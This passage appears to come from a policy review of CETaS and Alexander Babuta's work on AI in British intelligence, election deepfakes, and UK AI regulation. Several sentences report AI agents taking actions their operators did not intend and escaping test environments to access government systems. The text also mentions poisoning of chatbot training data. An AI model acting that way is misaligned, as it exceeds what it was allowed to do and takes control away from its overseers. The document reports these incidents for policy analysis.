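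Public documents show little sign that the report's recommendations have been adopted. PHIA's standards and its guidance on uncertainty both date from March 2025, 11 months after the report, and neither mentions AI. *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, updated in January 2025, says expert analysts should look for ways to improve their methods with "emerging technologies", but it lists no specific AI skill. The Joint Intelligence Organisation lists the impact of emerging technologies among its projects without giving details. Some guidance exists elsewhere. Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, published *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* in 2023, before the CETaS report, and the Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* serves government analysts in general.

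Training and accreditation also seem underdeveloped. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay, argues that many analysts still can't judge what AI tools are doing. It says they don't need to learn to build models, but should know what questions a tool can answer, what data it learned from and what its output represents. The essay relies mainly on three earlier publications, including a consultancy's report from 2019, so it is weak evidence about British training. On accreditation, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that supply of and demand for AI testing services were still limited. Babuta did not co-author that paper.

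The agencies may have done more in private. The 2024 report mentioned detailed internal policies on AI, and Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that the agencies' use of such tools is almost entirely secret. But PHIA publishes its rules on other kinds of uncertainty, and those rules do not cover AI, so any standard wording is probably unfinished or not yet in general use.

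### Whether newer models change the advice

More capable models strengthen the argument from comprehensive coverage, because they make it easier to show that software finds things analysts miss. They also make the software harder to describe with a simple error rate. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The minister also reported that over the summer AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents.

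The statement was about AI agents in general, but it matters for the accreditation proposal. An agent that spends hours choosing its own searches has no single error rate, because its behaviour depends on the task. An accredited system could still search the evidence in a way nobody had tested. Analysts would need a record of what it searched and what it ignored, as well as a confidence score. PHIA already tells analysts to record their methods, and it could extend that rule to agents.

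Deborah Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative. The officials in the 2024 exercise, by contrast, were if anything too cautious. If Pfaff is right, the more serious mistakes may now happen earlier, when an analyst accepts a persuasive draft before it reaches a minister. Training analysts would address that more directly than telling the minister that the analyst used AI.

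## AI-enabled threats, election security and UK AI regulation

The 2020 study for GCHQ also considered how Britain's enemies might use AI. Babuta and his colleagues expected the most capable hostile states to lead, partly because those states don't work under the same legal limits as British agencies, and expected criminal groups to follow. The study grouped the dangers into threats to digital, political and physical security.

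### Three classes of hostile use

The digital threats were mostly more adaptable versions of existing attacks. Malware might keep changing its recognisable features until antivirus programs could no longer spot it. AI might also automate social engineering, or tricking people into giving an attacker access. It could use what someone has posted online to write messages that seem to come from people they know. Britain's own use of AI would give attackers another way in. Attackers who tamper with a system's training data may be able to make it behave erratically, or teach a security program to treat malware as safe.

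The main political threat was the deepfake, a realistic fake video, image or recording produced with machine learning. In 2019 Samsung researchers showed that they could make a video of someone speaking from a single photograph. Before that year's general election, campaigners released a fake video of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsing each other for prime minister, as a warning to the public. Forensic experts could still identify such fakes easily in 2020, but Babuta and his co-authors pointed out that in an election the identification "might simply come too late". They also feared that a leader might act on false information before anyone had checked it, and cited a Pakistani minister who directed a nuclear threat at Israel in 2016 after reading a fake news story.

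The authors considered physical threats less immediate because they knew of few real cases. Terrorists might adapt commercial drones or self-driving vehicles for attacks, and the risk would grow as more vehicles and infrastructure went online.

That ranking looks less secure now. In October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The 2020 classification also leaves out accidents, because all its categories involve intent to harm. The MPs were worried about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

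### Counting fakes in the 2024 elections

CETaS published three studies of AI and elections in 2024. Babuta directed the centre and commented publicly on the work, but Sam Stockwell, a research associate there, was the lead author each time.

The first, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*, came out on 29 May, five weeks before the vote. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive attempt to change what a public believes or does. Horton (2024) reports in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* that Stockwell's team found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections (17%). The 112 included elections due later in 2024, so the rate among those already held was probably higher. An election with one fake clip also counts the same in this figure as one with a sustained campaign.

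In September, Stockwell's *Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections* counted individual fakes instead. There were 16 confirmed viral cases in the UK campaign and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran wrote the November study, *Safeguarding Future Elections*, on the US presidential race, according to a review by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). They found far more viral AI disinformation in the US than in earlier elections, though they called the volume relatively moderate. Stockwell (2025) explained in *Lessons Learned* that AI bot farms had posed as American voters and fake celebrity endorsements had circulated, but there was no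 sign of a measurable effect on the result.

In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell later gave MPs two reasons for the small effect. Voters saw much less misleading AI content than ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers. Those who did see deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the deepfakes reinforced existing loyalties and changed few minds.

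For the UK election, CETaS monitored public reports of how people were using AI, so its count would miss fakes that circulated only in private messaging groups or were so good that nobody recognised them. Because the figures cover only fakes that became popular and were identified, they are probably a fair guide to the most conspicuous cases but not to the total.

None of this confirms or refutes the 2020 warning about a fake being exposed too late. In early 2024 fakes appeared in the US, where Joe Biden seemed to urge people not to vote, and in Taiwan's presidential election. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that people uncovered both quickly. A fake released on polling day would be harder to counter, because British broadcasting restrictions limit what the media can report then. The May study expected false claims about how, where and when to vote at that stage, and false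 declarations of victory afterwards. An attack of that kind in a close race would properly test the warning, but CETaS does not appear to have found one in 2024.

### Harms short of a changed result

The clearest harm was to individuals. People depicted in the fakes suffered spikes in online harassment, according to *AI disinformation* (2024), an article from the centre in The Strategist. Some female politicians discovered deepfake pornography of themselves, and many of the politicians affected said they felt distressed or sick. Stockwell warned that this could discourage women from standing. Another candidate received abuse even though there was no fake. Their profile picture seemed to have been edited with AI software, which led to rumours that they did not exist.

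The Russian efforts were clumsy. In an operation called CopyCop, operators pasted real news stories into chatbots, which rewrote them to suit Russian aims. Many of the articles still contained the operators' instructions and attracted little interest, though Russian media influencers passed some on to tens of thousands of users. Most of the viral AI fakes in the UK campaign came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking.

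Babuta's statements were more cautious than the publicity around them. In May 2024 he said that "we shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure", but that regulators could do more to help people tell fact from fiction. He shares the byline of a magazine summary of the May study (Stockwell and Babuta, 2024), though its headline, "Ticking Time Bomb", is less cautious. After the November study he said the fear of interference could be "equally damaging to democracy" as malicious content itself. The magazine that printed this remark in January 2025 still called him director of CETaS, a title the government had used for him in April 2024.

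"Equally" is stronger than the available evidence supports. The rumour about the candidate shows that suspicion of AI can hurt someone, but nobody has compared the damage from fear of AI with the damage from fakes. If Babuta is right, this is a problem for CETaS, because its warnings could add to the fear.

### What CETaS wanted regulators to do

Before the vote, Stockwell's team wanted the Electoral Commission and Ofcom, the media regulator, to seek voluntary agreements with parties on using AI and to require clear labels on AI-generated election material. The team also wanted officials to join local election staff, the media and the platforms in rehearsing their response to a deepfake of a candidate.

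The November proposals covered the creation, spread and reception of false content. The government would review defamation, privacy and electoral law to deter people from making fakes, and attach records of origin to its own digital content so that people could verify it. Ofcom would write a code of conduct on disinformation to slow its spread. The press regulator would revise its guidance on covering viral falsehoods, and schools would have to teach pupils how to check what they see. Platforms would have to give trusted researchers data on harmful campaigns.

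Data access is probably the most useful of these, because it would let researchers see who encountered a fake instead of inferring this from public reports. Another proposal, in the January 2025 evidence, was to amend the Elections Act 2022. Online campaign material must already carry a notice identifying it as such, and the amendment would add a record of who had digitally edited an advert and how. This would help with parties and campaigners who obey the law but do little about the anonymous users behind most of the viral fakes.

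### Whether a small effect means a small threat

Carr and Köhler found AI disinformation less common and less effective than widely expected. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper on the debate, cites an early prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Researchers broadly agree that this did not happen, but they draw different lessons.

CIVICUS (2025), an international civil society alliance, sees the danger as cumulative, with AI fakes, cruder fakes and the platforms' algorithms together eroding trust in elections, journalism and institutions. CETaS takes a similar position. This view is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. CETaS saw people online who were confused about what was real, and Carter reported for the news site DIGIT that a separate survey found 87.4% of people in the UK were concerned about deepfakes affecting the election. Neither finding shows that trust fell or that AI was the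 cause.

Researchers could easily miss an effect large enough to matter, which is a better reason for caution. If a fake recording persuaded one voter in 200 to switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, a poll of 1,000 people would not detect the change, because its margin of error is about three percentage points. But in a constituency where 45,000 people vote, 225 of them would switch, cutting the leader's majority by 450, enough to decide a close seat. Stockwell thought local elections were at higher risk because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

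Interference can also lead to an election being repeated, as it did in Romania. In December 2024, the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, and Romanians had to vote again. According to IVADO (2025), a Canadian AI research consortium, Romanian intelligence had reported a Russian campaign that used propaganda, AI-generated content and AI-generated accounts. Russia had also presumably organised about 85,000 cyber attacks on the electoral authority. In January 2025, Stockwell told MPs that there was no conclusive evidence of AI meaningfully affecting a result in 2024. The Romanian case did not contradict this, because nobody had separated AI's contribution from the rest of the interference.

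The 2024 studies are good evidence that the AI tools of that year did not swing a large national election, but weak evidence about later tools.

### Influence operations since 2024

CETaS has since found more varied misuse of AI. Stockwell (2025) reports in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* that during the 2025 elections, criminals used AI for financial scams, and others used it to reduce turnout or to make disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties made these problems worse. Attackers also poisoned the data behind chatbots, a kind of attack that the 2020 study had treated as a digital threat. A voter who asks a poisoned chatbot about a candidate may get a false answer.

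In February 2026 the centre turned to emergencies, when people want information before anyone can check it. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes proposals for AI companies to share threat intelligence and for Ofcom to examine how people make money from AI disinformation. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* gives the scale in its title. This work is closer than the election studies to the 2020 concern about leaders reacting to false information.

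### The article on UK AI regulation

Stockwell told MPs that Ofcom and the Electoral Commission both had duties concerning election disinformation, but that it was unclear whether either had the powers and resources to deal with serious AI threats. Two years earlier, Babuta had co-written an article on the wider problem, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023), which examined the government's plan to regulate AI through existing regulators. Babuta was the second of six authors, and the article appeared in Internet Policy Review.

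The government had published the plan as a white paper in March 2023. Each regulator would deal with AI in its own field, with the data protection authority handling personal data and the medicines regulator handling medical software. All would apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. The principles would have no legal force at first, because the government feared that early legal duties would hold back innovation. A central team in government would monitor risks that crossed sectors.

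The authors saw advantages in this. An AI system that helps diagnose cancer needs closer scrutiny than one that plans deliveries, and a specialist regulator should know what to look for. Regulators can also update guidance faster than Parliament can change a law. The EU was already having to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models. The authors thought the UK could lead in AI assurance, the testing and documentation that give users justified confidence in a system. They thought it could also lead in "sandboxes", where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

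Their main objection was that the government was weakening the regulators on which its plan depended. The white paper gave regulators no new powers or money. A draft bill would have required the data protection authority to seek government approval for its codes of practice and to promote growth and innovation. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, where Babuta had worked, originally had a mandate to make recommendations that ministers had to answer in public. By 2023 it mostly worked in partnership with public bodies that could ignore its advice. The authors argued that weak checks would not help innovation, since scandals and legal uncertainty would make organisations reluctant to use AI.

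The authors thought the plan was unlikely to be adequate for general-purpose AI, which is harder to regulate because a hospital, a bank and a political campaign can all use the same language model. Several regulators may each see part of the risk while none is responsible for the model. They may also interpret the principles differently, which would let companies look for the least demanding interpretation.

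The UK also faced political limits. Scotland had its own AI strategy, with more emphasis on ethics, and parts of the EU's AI Act might apply in Northern Ireland. Companies that sell across Europe would probably follow EU rules for many high-risk systems whatever the UK decided.

Roberts and his co-authors wanted the government to give the five principles legal force immediately and to fund the central team properly, perhaps by expanding the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Regulators would meanwhile clarify how existing law applies to language models and consider whether they needed new rules. Ministers from the four UK nations would meet regularly on digital policy, and the government would repair its relations with the EU.

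These proposals deal better with weak regulators than with general-purpose models. A legal duty to apply the principles would make a health regulator take AI more seriously, but it would not clearly give anyone the power to inspect a model before its release. The proposals left open the possibility of separate legislation for general-purpose models, and whether to introduce it is now the main question in British AI policy.

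### The AI Security Institute and the missing law

The UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported on 18 November 2026. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests and studies advanced models. The committee thought highly of its expertise but noted that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. It has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident. If its scientists think a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, the institute cannot make the company act.

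The committee identified ten gaps. Among them, nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, no law requires companies to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a deployment. Among other measures, the MPs suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which goes further than the 2023 proposal that would have put the duty on regulators. They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international convention, partly because American and Chinese companies outside UK jurisdiction make most of the leading models.

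Ministers have moved towards regulation but have not decided how far to go. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models. It also announced that ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI systems that escape human control, and look at how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so it looks like an indirect way to regulate AI developers. Narayan, the AI minister, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", though for now this is only a request.

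Journalists noticed the same hesitation that month. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, thought the institute was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. If it gained the power to compel companies, it might lose some of the goodwill that now gets it access, but it can rely on that goodwill least when a test result threatens an expensive launch.

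The available sources contain no 2026 statement by Babuta on frontier AI and no parliamentary evidence in his name, though he may have given some. It is therefore unclear whether he would still rely mainly on existing regulators.

### Protecting AI research from espionage

One of the committee's ten gaps concerns irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publishing research raises a similar difficulty, because hostile states can read it too. To address this, a 2025 CETaS report on protecting British AI research from espionage proposed reviewing the risks of research before publication.

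Such a review would catch problems in time to remove sensitive details, but it would also hinder open science. Researchers find errors in each other's work by reading it, and a delay of a few months matters in a field that moves this quickly. A cautious reviewer might also hold back a paper on a weakness in AI systems that defenders need to know about. The case for review is therefore strongest for the few papers whose methods would substantially help an attacker, and much weaker for AI research in general.
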